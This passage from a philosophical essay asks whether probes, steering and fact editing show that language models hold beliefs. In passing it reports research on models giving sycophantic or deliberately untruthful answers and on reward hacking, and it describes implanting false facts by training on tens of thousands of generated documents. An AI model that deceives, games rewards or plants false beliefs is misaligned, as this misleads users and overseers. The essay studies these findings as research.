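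Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adjust to whatever role it is playing, and the results fit that explanation better than a change of belief. People do change their minds in conversation, and a model that learned something new ought to change its state. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* leaves open how stable a model's beliefs should be over a conversation. But a speech about chakras gives the model no good evidence about them, and people who switch sides with every turn in a debate are usually arguing rather than changing their minds. A science fiction story also had much less effect than a conversation in which the model had seemed to make the claims itself.

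The study covers only a few conversations, and the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (that is, conscious experiences) is disputable, though the questions about chakras are clearer. A reversed score doesn't show that information about truth has disappeared from the activations. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe can fail even when another simple probe could still recover the truth. Lampinen and colleagues showed that one carefully trained direction doesn't keep its meaning across conversations, which leaves open whether another direction could.

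### What the first premise may claim

The first premise is plausible if it means that, when a language model processes a short statement about a settled matter of fact outside any misleading context, its activations carry information about whether the statement is true. Probes succeed across subjects, with negation and across different types of truth, which would be hard to explain if they detected only familiarity or topic. A dispositionalist who defends her view by claiming that they detect only these is relying on an empirical claim that now looks weak.

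The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that a model has one state that marks truth in every context. Probes trained on ordinary facts fail on sycophantic answers, standard probes misclassify statements about invented things, and a direction that separates fact from falsehood at the start of a conversation can classify them the opposite way by the end. Nobody has yet ruled out that the model has several states that each track truth in some domain. Nor has anyone ruled out that it has a state that tracks what is correct to say in the current context, which is usually the truth because developers train chat models to answer truthfully.

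It is also unclear how far the results apply to the most capable models. These recent studies used openly downloadable models with up to 70 billion parameters. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found more consistent truth directions in more capable models, which suggests that the evidence might improve with scale. But Lampinen and colleagues found that scores changed more over a conversation in the 27-billion-parameter model than in a 12-billion one, and hardly changed in a 4-billion one. So a larger model may separate true statements from false ones more cleanly but also rearrange them more readily when a conversation gives it a new role.

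## Whether models act on the states that probes read

The argument's second premise is that language models act on the state that probes find. Even a perfectly accurate probe cannot establish this, because a model might compute information about truth and never use it.

Information is decodable if a probe can recover it. A probe is trained to predict labels from activations, without regard to the model's output, so its training doesn't favour information that the model uses. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers. Its later layers compute the answer from the first number alone, while the second happens to be positive for true statements and negative for false ones. A probe that reads the second number would classify every statement correctly, but changing that number would not affect any of the model's answers.

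*The Truth Was Never Gone* describes what may be a real case. One model in the study, trained with rewards, never answered truthfully in episodes that involved a rival, though a simple probe could still recover the true answer perfectly. The researchers pushed the model's activations along the probe's direction at four strengths, in 1,000 episodes each, and it still never answered truthfully. This shows that a probe can be perfect even when steering along its direction has no visible effect. It doesn't show that the model doesn't use the information, because the pushes were small, at most 8.6% of the typical length of an activation.

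### How an intervention tests use

Steering can test whether a model uses the information. A well-controlled experiment has five steps:

1. Fit a direction to the activations from one set of questions, and keep other questions for the test.
2. Choose a layer, and scale the direction so that its length is a known fraction of an activation's usual length.
3. Run the model on the test questions with the direction added at that layer, then again with it subtracted.
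4. Repeat this with control directions of the same length, such as a random one and one at right angles to the truth direction.
5. Compare the effects on the output.

Researchers can also remove the information along a direction by giving every activation the same score. In the invented model used earlier to explain probes, the truth direction was (3, 1) and the cut-off was 10. Moving (3, 2) to (2.7, 1.9) and (1, 3) to (2.2, 3.4) gives both a score of 10, so the score no longer separates the true statement from the false one. If the model relied on that score, its answers should get worse.

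*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an experiment of the first kind on Alibaba's Qwen2-7B. The researchers used 200 questions to find a direction for correct answers, then tested it on 617 others by pushing the model's activations backward or forward along it by up to a quarter of their average length. The model's results were 9.1 percentage points better with the strongest forward push than with the strongest backward one. The difference was −0.8 points for a random direction and −0.3 for a direction at right angles to the learned one, and neither was statistically significant. The model's output therefore depends on something that lies along the learned direction.

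*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows why the controls matter. The researchers trained probes to predict a model's yes-or-no answer before it had written any reasoning. Steering towards the opposite answer always flipped the final answer more often than steering at right angles to the probe's direction, but this control steering also had a "non-negligible" effect. Without the control, the researchers would have overestimated how much the probe's direction mattered. Larger models were harder to disrupt with control steering.

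### Steering along truth directions

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark also steered the models they probed. They moved the activations of false statements towards those of true ones and measured how much more likely the model became to call the false statements true. Of the directions they tried, the one with the largest effect was the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. In the same year, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, which shifts a model's activations in a truth direction while the model is writing an answer. The method reduced the number of false claims without further training.

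A direction that works well for probing doesn't always work well for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) compares the two uses for several properties, including truthfulness. It found that in one early layer of a LLaMA model and one early layer of a Gemma model, the difference between average activations didn't steer the model at all.

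Mendozza and Søgaard tested use together with accuracy, coherence and uniformity, the other three conditions on a belief-like state. They trained simple probes on the models' residual stream and on single attention heads. The residual stream is the running vector for each token, to which every layer adds its results. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head brings in certain information from earlier tokens.

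*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* found that large models distinguish true statements from false ones well, and that steering along the probes' directions reliably changes the models' later behavior. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. If these results hold up, researchers could steer models more precisely, since steering one head changes less of the computation than steering the whole vector.

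Mendozza and Søgaard say that their results fit some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, and support the view that language models can have propositional attitudes on those accounts. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what typically causes it and what it causes in turn. On a minimal version, a state needs to play only the core of that causal role. A language model could meet this standard much more easily than Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's psychofunctionalist one.

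### Paris or New York

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested models for a possible sign of consciousness that requires an agent to form beliefs, act on them and revise them by monitoring its own thinking. For their test, a belief was any representation of a concept that emerges while the model processes a question, and an action was the model's final answer. They avoided truth probes because it is hard to tell whether these read what is true or what the model takes to be true.

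In one example, the prompt says that according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and then asks what the capital is. The model writes out some reasoning before it answers. To test whether an activation from this reasoning represents Paris, the researchers copy it into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". The activation scores 1 for Paris if the model's continuation mentions Paris, and 0 otherwise. They call the average score over tokens and layers the dominance of Paris. If 40% of the activations yield Paris and 10% yield New York, the dominance of Paris is 0.3 higher than that of New York.

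The researchers ran 300 factual questions through Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. With no misleading text in the prompt, the correct answer had a median lead of 0.45 in Gemma and 0.61 in Llama. When the prompt included an assertion of a wrong answer, the lead fell to −0.35 in Gemma, where the wrong answer was now ahead, and to 0.21 in Llama. Mentioning the wrong answer neutrally, as in "New York is a city", had a much smaller effect. The wrong answer also gained more when it was attributed to an encyclopedia than to an anonymous Reddit post. So the measure depends on whether an answer is asserted and on the source given for it, as well as on the words in the prompt.

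The researchers then tested whether these states affect the answer. They took an activation that represented the answer the model had not chosen and added it at every tenth token of the reasoning, stopping before the final answer. They did this for the factual questions and for questions about pronouns, such as what "it" refers to in "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen". They used 100 examples of each. The table shows how often the model's preference between the two answers moved in the expected direction:

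| Question | Answer the push favoured | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The wrong answer in the prompt | 85.4% | 75.5% |
| Fact | The correct answer | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Pronoun | The implausible reading | 67.3% | 82.6% |
| Pronoun | The plausible reading | 73.5% | 71.4% |

A push could succeed without changing the model's answer. For example, it counted as a success if it weakened a strong preference for Paris but the model still answered "Paris". The researchers compared their results with a chance rate of 50%, but they reported no pushes with random vectors. This omission matters because they always pushed towards the answer the model had not chosen. A push that only confused the model would also tend to weaken its preference for its chosen answer, so it might succeed more than half the time. However, the researchers kept each activation at its original length and looked for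 the weakest settings that worked, which makes serious confusion less likely.

Representing New York is also different from representing the claim that New York is the capital of France, and even more different from marking that claim as true. So the study gives some evidence that models act on their inner states, but not that they act on the states truth probes read. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues cite Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* to support defining beliefs by their effect on behaviour, but on his theory the representation that has this effect is not the belief.

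### States a model never enters

Random pushes can't rule out every misleading result. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes "hidden pathways", which are parts of a model that stay inactive on ordinary input but affect its behaviour when researchers intervene. Suppose the first number in a model's activations never goes above 6 on real sentences, but a component in a later layer makes the model say yes whenever that number goes above 10. A push that raises the number to 12 will reliably produce a yes, while a push of the same length in another direction may do nothing. The experiment would look like a success, even though the component plays no part in how the model normally answers.

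Even when an experimenter steers an activation towards a normal state, it can pass through abnormal ones on the way. Suppose a model encodes the months as points on a circle, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0). If an experimenter moves the activation in a straight line from January to July, it passes through (0, 0), which doesn't represent any month. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) contrasts this linear steering with a method that follows the curve on which the model's activations lie. In the example, that method would move the activation around the circle, through April.

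Adding a truth direction is linear steering, so it carries this risk. Researchers can reduce the risk by making only small changes to the activations, but then they may miss information that the model uses. That is one possible explanation of the result with rivals. Researchers can also replace an activation with one they recorded while the model processed another real sentence. This guarantees that the model sometimes enters the new state without intervention, though perhaps never in that context.

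### Changing an answer or changing a premise

Suppose a push makes a model say that Chicago is in Canada. The model may now treat this as a fact, or the push may have changed only what it says, as Ana's stinginess changed only what she told her guest about the beer. An experimenter could test this by asking, while the push continues, which currency the shops in Chicago take. The model is using the claim as a premise if it answers "Canadian dollars", but not if it answers "US dollars".

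Most of these experiments don't include such a question. Marks and Tegmark measured whether a model called a statement true, and *The Confidence Manifold* reports results on the test questions themselves. Inference-time intervention makes a model's answers more truthful, but this doesn't show that the model reasons from different premises. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* explicitly uses directions for "yes" and "no". A truth direction could also partly be a "yes" direction if researchers always ask questions whose true answer is yes. They can check by also asking whether Chicago is outside Canada. A push that makes the model treat Chicago as Canadian should make it answer "no", while a push that only favours "yes" should not.

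*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* suggests a more demanding test of use. When a model's false beliefs are replaced with true ones, it should generally get better at whatever tasks it performs. For example, an intervention that corrects a model's answer about where Chicago is should also improve the travel plans it writes.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, came closer to testing reasoning. They gave Llama2-13b school science questions with relevant premises. In one example, the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter, and the question is whether New York's shortest days come in December or June. They pushed the activations of the premises along a direction from true towards false in layers 8 to 14, then used the same direction to read how probable the model represented each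 answer to be. By this measure, answers that followed from the premises became less probable, by about ten percentage points at most, and answers that contradicted the premises became more probable.

This is what we would expect if the model used the premises to assess the answers. But we might see the same pattern if the push merely damaged the premises. Without usable premises, the model would favour December less strongly and reject June less strongly, so both probabilities would move back towards the middle. The researchers have a partial reply. All their pushes had the same length, yet directions from different kinds of probe had effects of different sizes, so any damage can't have depended on length alone.

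Schouten and colleagues measured the effect only in the model's activations, so their experiment shows one internal state influencing another but not whether this changes what the model writes. Their probes also responded to text that should have made no difference. In the smaller Llama2-7b, adding an unrelated or scrambled premise often changed the output of probes trained on questions without premises about as much as adding the real premise did.

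Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tested whether the state affects anything besides the model's answer. They showed each model 30 questions, each labeled from 1 to 3 for how dominant a particular answer had been in the model's own activations. Without explaining the labels, they asked the model to label more questions. On factual questions, Gemma chose the right label 42% to 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They then added a representation of a wrong answer to Gemma's activations without changing the text. Gemma gave that answer the highest dominance label on 47% of questions, up from 17%. The state can therefore affect more than which answer the model gives, but assigning a label is different from reasoning from a premise.

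There is fairly good evidence that some truth directions affect what models answer, but much weaker evidence that models reason from the information encoded along them. Other researchers have swapped a model's representation of an intermediate concept while it answers a two-step question. This is a better test of reasoning, but the swapped state represents a thing rather than the truth of a statement.

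### Why both theories can accept a positive result

Suppose better experiments remove these doubts, and a small push, well within the model's normal range, makes it say that Chicago is in Canada, quote Chicago prices in Canadian dollars and tell a visitor from Detroit to bring a passport. A representationalist would say that the researchers changed what the model believes by changing one of its representations. A dispositionalist would say that they changed the model's dispositions by changing the ground of those dispositions, as a glassmaker makes glass less fragile by heating it and cooling it quickly. She could agree that the model now comes much closer to having the belief* that Chicago is in Canada, because that belief* requires the answers it now gives about money and passports.

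*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* sets out the reasoning behind many experiments of this kind. Researchers list the functions that common sense gives to belief and look for an inner state that performs them. If they find one, they conclude that the model has beliefs. A dispositionalist could draw up much of the same list, since Schwitzgebel's stereotypes also come from common sense. She can also accept that the model has beliefs without accepting that the inner state is one. Steering can't settle whether it is, because representationalists and dispositionalists both expect that changing the state will change the behaviour.

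A negative result would be a bigger problem for representationalists than for dispositionalists. If nothing a model did depended on the state that a probe reads, representationalists would have to look for the model's beliefs elsewhere in its activations or say that it has none. Dispositionalists could still judge the model by its dispositions.

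## Whether the internal states are what representationalists mean by beliefs

Even if a truth probe works perfectly and the model acts on the state the probe reads, the argument still requires its third premise, that this state is what representationalists mean by a belief.

A truth score alone doesn't show what a belief is about. The sentences "There are eight planets" and "Rome is in Italy" should both score high along the truth direction, so the rest of the activation must encode the difference in their content.

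Some probes also recover content. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes work by Feng and colleagues on short texts about where people live. One probe finds the names in a text, such as Greg, and another finds the countries, such as Italy. A third can match each name to its country because their vectors have matching values in one part of the activation space. Together, the probes yield the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. This is much closer to a structured representation than a truth score is. But the researchers chose in advance which kind of fact to look for, and the probes recover information from the input text rather than information the model learned in training.

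### Judgements and standing beliefs

Ana has a standing belief that there are eight planets, even while she is asleep, but she makes that judgement only when she considers the question. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's activations would encode its judgements and its weights would encode its standing beliefs. A model has activations only while it processes text, and a truth probe reads only activations. The weights are the numbers that developers set during training and that the model uses to compute every activation.

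*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why the difference matters. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, either through a persuasive prompt or through further training on documents that treated the false facts as true. They then trained a truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to pairs of statements, one giving the real fact and the other the false one. With both methods, the probe mostly classified the false fact as true and the real one as false, except when the false fact was absurd.

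The prompted models often gave up the false fact when the researchers told them to answer from common sense and first principles, or had another model argue with them for four turns. The trained models usually kept the false fact under the same challenges. So the probe gave much the same result whether a model was only going along with a claim or would defend it.

Representationalists have an answer. On their view, a judgement is what happens when a stored representation becomes active, so a probe might detect a belief in use. But then they need evidence of the store. The four theses that Schwitzgebel attributes to "industrial-strength" representationalism say what such a store would be like:

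| Thesis | What it implies if a model believes that there are eight planets |
|---|---|
| Presence | The model contains a representation with that content. |
| Discreteness | The representation is either there or not there, with hardly any cases in between. |
| Kinematics | It combines with other representations because of its content, for example to yield the conclusion that there are more planets than days in a week. |
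| Specificity | When the model draws that conclusion, it uses this representation and not a near neighbour, such as "there are at least eight planets". |

### Editing a fact

In 2022, Meng and colleagues made the best-known attempt to find where a model stores a fact, using a method called causal tracing, which Chalmers describes. They gave GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it continued with "Paris". They then scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer produced "Paris", and put the original activations back one place at a time to see which restored the answer. Certain activations in a middle layer mattered most, apart from those for the last token at the last layer, where the answer has to appear anyway.

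Researchers can then adjust the weights at that layer until the model outputs "Rome". When users want to see the Eiffel Tower, the edited model also generates advice to fly to Rome. The edit seems to have replaced one stored belief with another.

Chalmers gives reasons to doubt this. The edited model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Models also seem to handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, though the words mean the same thing. So the edit may have changed what the model says after certain words, more than which things it takes to be in Rome. Peter Hase and colleagues added another reason in 2023, when they found that the layers picked out by causal tracing were not reliably the best ones to edit.

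Slocum and colleagues tested a more recent editing method, AlphaEdit, on false facts, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. They wrote a long description of a world in which this was true, split it into single-sentence claims and edited each claim into the model. They then gave the model tasks that depended on the false fact without mentioning it: writing code for a smart oven, answering a question about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimating what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. The edited models did poorly throughout, often picking up one aspect of the false fact without the others.

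If models stored their beliefs as separate sentences, replacing those sentences should be a good way to change the beliefs. AlphaEdit's failure is some evidence that models don't store beliefs this way, though AlphaEdit may just be a crude tool.

### Implanting a fact

Training on documents worked much better. For each false fact, Slocum and colleagues had a language model write roughly 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and mixed them with as many ordinary web pages. The trained models usually applied the false fact in all three kinds of task. One trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The variety of the documents mattered a great deal, and training on paraphrases of a single description worked less well.

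That makes sense if believing something involves many connections to other things. A representationalist can say that the documents created many linked representations, and a dispositionalist can say that they created many related dispositions. Neither account requires the belief to be stored as one new sentence in the weights.

Implanted beliefs don't always affect what models do. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), models reliably expressed the implanted belief when researchers asked about it directly, but often showed no sign of it during tasks. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), implanted beliefs about reward hacking (cheating to get a high score in training) didn't stop models that learned to cheat from going on to misbehave in other ways.

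A model can also show much of the same behaviour without having the fact in its weights. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document followed a tag in the prompt that stated its fact. They then used the tag to state a false fact the model had never seen, and counted how often it acted on the fact without mentioning its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 other facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

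On estimates and questions about consequences, this model reasoned from most kinds of new fact nearly as often as a model trained on documents about that fact, but it gave up the fact more easily when a user pushed back. If someone deletes the tag, the model has no trace of the fact. The weights contain only a general readiness to treat whatever is in the tag as known. Representationalists can say that the prompt and the activations hold the representation, but then it isn't the lasting store that Presence seemed to describe. Sutradhar and Roger avoid the question by stipulating that a model believes a fact if it behaves as if it does.

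### Recalling a fact in reverse

The edited model's failure to name the tower in Rome resembles a more general failure that Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 and called the reversal curse. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. Models that the researchers trained on invented facts in one order also failed to answer questions in the other order.

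Someone with a mental sentence made up of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", "is the mother of" and "Tom Cruise" should be able to get from either name to the other. Models' failure to do this suggests that their weights store something more like a habit of continuing from one name to the other. When the sentence is in the prompt, models can usually answer in both directions. So there is better evidence for structured representations in activations than in weights, which is awkward for representationalists who locate standing beliefs in the weights.

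The representationalist can reply that storing something is different from being able to retrieve it. *Against dispositionalism* relies on this distinction to explain forgetting, and people also find some things, such as the alphabet, hard to retrieve in reverse. The reply is fair, but it means that the stored sentence is harder to detect.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4, and later models may well score higher. Higher scores alone wouldn't settle the matter, because developers can reduce the problem by training a model on facts in both orders, and a model that succeeds for this reason may have learned a separate habit for each order.

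### Eight planets and fewer than 127

To challenge representationalists, Schwitzgebel asked whether someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than ten, fewer than eleven and fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose in *Against dispositionalism* that a person stores "there are eight planets" and infers "there are fewer than 127 planets", so she should take longer to judge the second claim than the first.

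They add that other things have to be equal, so the test compares similar claims. Retrieving an old password may take longer than working out whether the universe contains more atoms than there have been Presidents Bush, a question most people have never considered.

Reaction times are no use for a language model that answers at once, since every token passes through the same number of layers. But researchers can check at which layer the truth of a claim becomes readable. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions appear in later layers for statements that take more work to check. If a model stores "there are eight planets" and derives "there are fewer than 127 planets" from it, the truth of the second claim should become readable in a later layer. But the familiar difficulties remain, since the model has probably read the first claim far more often and may need extra layers to process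 the comparison in the second.

Changing the supposedly stored claim would be a better test. Suppose a model believes that a small town has eight bridges, and researchers train it on documents in which the town has twelve. If the model derived "the town has fewer than ten bridges" from "the town has eight bridges", it should now reject the claim about ten, even if no document mentions ten. If it stored the claim about ten separately, it might still accept that claim. The claim that the town has fewer than 127 bridges wouldn't work for this test, because it is true either way. Bridges are a better choice than planets because Slocum and colleagues found that facts contradicting basic knowledge are hard to implant.

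Their results suggest that the derived claim would often change, since implanted facts altered estimates several steps away. This gives representationalists a way to find out which claims depend on which, which they lacked in the case of Cynthia's beer. But both claims about the bridges might depend on a broader picture of the town, and then neither would be the stored one. So the evidence supports only a weak form of Presence, on which something in a model makes it act on a fact in many settings. Nobody has found a separate representation for each fact.

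### Graded scores and overlapping features

Truth scores come in degrees. In the invented model used earlier to explain probes, the true statements scored 11, 13 and 19. This variation is compatible with Discreteness, because an all-or-nothing state can produce graded measurements. The voltages in a computer's memory vary slightly, for example, but the computer treats each one as a 0 or a 1. To test Discreteness, researchers would have to see whether scores fall into two groups with few in between. They could also push an activation gradually along the truth direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes smoothly or abruptly.

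How models hold concepts provides better evidence of partial presence. In one experiment from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers told the company's model, Claude, to think about a concept, told it not to, or didn't mention the concept. The concept was strongest in the activations when they told Claude to think about it, weaker when they told it not to, and weakest when they didn't mention it. But the experiment measured how active a concept is at the moment, and a representationalist can accept that an active representation may be strong or weak while insisting that a stored one is either there or not.

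Another method, the sparse autoencoder, seems to favour Discreteness. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Chalmers describes one that Anthropic researchers trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which only about 100 of the 34 million units are active at a time. One unit responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers increased its activity, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge.

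The units divide neatly into active and inactive partly because the researchers train the autoencoder to keep most of them at zero. The units also overlap in what they respond to. For example, other bridges sometimes activate the Golden Gate unit. Just over half of London's 32 boroughs had their own unit. It would be odd to conclude that Claude had a concept of those boroughs but not of the others, since a larger autoencoder might have found units for more of them.

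Implanted facts also resemble genuine knowledge only in some respects. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained probes specifically to tell false facts, including implanted ones, from true ones, and tested each probe on a subject it hadn't been trained on. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed those about events after the model's original training and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

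An ordinary truth probe can classify an implanted fact as true while a more specialised one still distinguishes it from other facts. The generated documents used to implant the fact contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the specialised probe may have detected traces of that, so the result needn't mean that the model half believes the fact. Researchers have not yet shown that these internal states are discrete. Their measurements so far come in degrees, and where the units look discrete, the researchers designed the method to produce discrete units.

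### Spiders, ants and silent steps

Kinematics has the best evidence of the four theses. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a model that was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and its activations represented Texas as an intermediate step. When Anthropic researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento".

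Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a more general way to find such intermediate steps, called the Jacobian lens. They measured how a tiny change to an activation at one layer affects the model's final layer, both at that token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to remove whatever was peculiar to any one of them. In symbols, if h(l, t) is the activation at layer l and token t, the lens for that layer is

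J(l) = the average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(l, t), for all t′ from t onwards.

The researchers multiply an activation by J(l) to estimate its effect on the final layer, then convert that estimate into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. They often include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

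One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered "8", and "spider" appeared in the lens partway through the layers. The researchers then exchanged the strengths of "spider" and "ant" in the activation and left everything else alone, so strengths of 5 and 0, for example, would become 0 and 5. Claude then answered "6".

In another experiment, the researchers made the same swap, from France to China, in four prompts. Claude changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese, the continent to Asia and the currency to the yuan. This resembles the inferential promiscuity that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum consider central to belief, since Claude used one representation appropriately in several inferences.

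Anthropic compares this set of concepts to a global workspace. According to an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain has a small shared workspace whose contents many specialised systems can use. Claude's version can hold only a few dozen concepts and makes up under 10% of the model's activity. When the researchers removed it, Claude still spoke fluently and found facts in a passage about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

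Much of what a model knows guides its output without passing through the workspace. The researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in good Spanish when asked to. A representationalist can reply that continuing a passage is a skill, like speaking grammatically, and that Kinematics concerns only reasoning.

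A more serious limitation is that the lens finds concepts such as "spider", which are neither true nor false, while a belief needs a whole proposition. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" might both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Suppose someone asks a model whether there are more planets than days in a week, "eight" appears in the lens, and swapping it for "five" changes the model's answer to no. That would show that the model reasons with the number, but not that it contains a representation that there are eight planets, or that it takes such a representation to be true.

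### Which content did the work

According to Specificity, there is a fact about which representation led Cynthia to the fridge, rather than one of its many near neighbours. We can easily blame poor instruments when we can't identify that representation in a person, but not when we can't identify one in a language model, because researchers can record and change any number in the model. They have something close to the brain-o-scope that Schwitzgebel imagined.

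So far, researchers have mostly compared concepts that are far apart. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the number of legs the model gives, but replacing it with "tarantula" or "arachnid" would not. The experiment therefore rules out "ant" as the cause of the original answer, but not "tarantula" or "arachnid". Causal tracing has a similar weakness, because researchers choose one fact to look for and then test whether it makes a difference.

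The mathematics of the lens creates a further problem. It gives one direction for every word in the vocabulary, and there are more words than numbers in an activation. As Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, there is then no unique way to break an activation down into words. Suppose an invented model has activations with two numbers and gives three words these directions:

| Word | Direction |
|---|---|
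| spider | (1, 0) |
| large | (0, 1) |
| tarantula | (1, 1) |

The activation (2, 2) can be described exactly as two parts "tarantula" or as two parts "spider" plus two parts "large", and there is no numerical reason to prefer either description. Gurnee and colleagues prefer descriptions that use few words, which would favour "tarantula". But they have to choose how many words to allow, and they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

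A representationalist might say that the content the model used depends on how the later layers respond. If they respond only to the first number, the model used "spider". This is sensible, and intervening on each number separately would test it. However, the part of an activation that the later layers use may not match any one word, let alone one sentence. In the planets example, it might fit "there are eight planets", "there are at least eight planets" and "Neptune is the eighth and last planet" about equally well.

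Chalmers meets the same difficulty when he proposes a "thought log", a running list of everything a system believes, wants and so on. If a system believes P, it arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q, so the complete list would never end. He suggests recording only active judgements or the most significant attitudes. Such a log would be useful, but someone would have to decide which attitudes are significant. Of the four theses, Specificity has gained the least from research on language models, and lack of access to internal states no longer explains why the question remains unanswered.

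### Whether models obey the laws of belief

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are psychofunctionalists, so they would not count a representation as a belief unless it obeyed the laws of belief, even if it met all four theses. Several of the laws they propose describe how beliefs change, and these fit language models poorly.

They hold, for example, that a belief grows stronger over time if a person leaves it alone. A model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again, so anything stored there is exactly as strong after a year without use. They also hold that a belief grows stronger each time a person thinks about it. Something similar may happen within one conversation. Slocum and colleagues found that once a model settled on a true or false claim early in its written reasoning, it rarely abandoned that claim later. But a new conversation starts from the same weights, so any extra strength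 is lost.

The evidence is mixed on whether models follow the law that people acquire beliefs automatically. Models absorb many false claims from documents during training, but the original Qwen3-8B seems to have treated false facts in a prompt as doubtful. Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens to count words such as "false" and "wrong" in its activations, and found far more of them when the fact in the tag was false than when there was no fact. After the special training, the count was about as low for false facts as for true ones.

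The law about cognitive dissonance has had the most direct test. In *Kernels of selfhood* (2025), published in PNAS, Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and colleagues had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then evaluate him. Its evaluations moved towards the position it had argued for. They moved much further when the researchers gave it an apparent choice about which essay to write, as dissonance theory predicts for people.

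People may not follow the theory so closely. When 39 laboratories repeated the essay experiment with students, reminding them of their freedom to refuse made no significant difference. If GPT-4o shows a strong effect of choice where people show little or none, one likely explanation is that it learned the pattern from decades of writing about dissonance. GPT-4o also had the essay in its context when it gave its evaluation, so the shift needn't reflect any lasting change. The study measured only what the model wrote. Even if GPT-4o has a truth direction, nobody has shown that the state this direction marks becomes less stable, or causes anything like discomfort, when the model encounters contrary evidence.

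The states that researchers have found are probably not beliefs by the psychofunctionalist standard. Chalmers would consider this standard too human-centred, because it could also exclude Martians who seem to believe things. He thinks AI systems may follow different psychological laws, and suggests using a broader notion of attitude for them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could accept that and still keep the word "belief" for states that follow the human laws. But some of those laws are a poor test for machines, because the evidence for them in people is weak. If people lack an effect too, its absence in a model doesn't show that the model has no beliefs.

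### Maps and other weaker forms

A representationalist need not accept all four theses. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello. Using probes, the researchers could identify from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activations to match a board with one black piece turned white, the network made moves that suited that board.

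The network seems to have something like a map of the board. Many sentences are true of a board with ten black pieces, including "there are more than three black pieces" and "there are fewer than 127". We don't need to ask which of these sentences the network stores, just as we don't need to ask which sentences a street map stores. A model might likewise represent the solar system as a structure with eight places for planets, and use that structure to work out that there are fewer than 127 planets. This account gives up the strict forms of Presence and Specificity but keeps the idea behind Kinematics, that what a system represents explains what it does.

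*Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) offers conditions for representation that such a state could meet. An internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables behaviour that holds up under small changes in conditions, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto represents the streets for someone who uses it to find her way, but not for someone who can only use it to mop up milk. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because the person finding her way doesn't use that information.

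The Othello network and the concepts in Claude's workspace plausibly meet these conditions. Yetman, with good reason, doesn't claim that such representations are beliefs. A player can picture a board she knows is imaginary, and the picture can guide her reasoning just as a real board would. A representation is a belief only if something distinguishes taking the world to be that way from supposing or imagining it.

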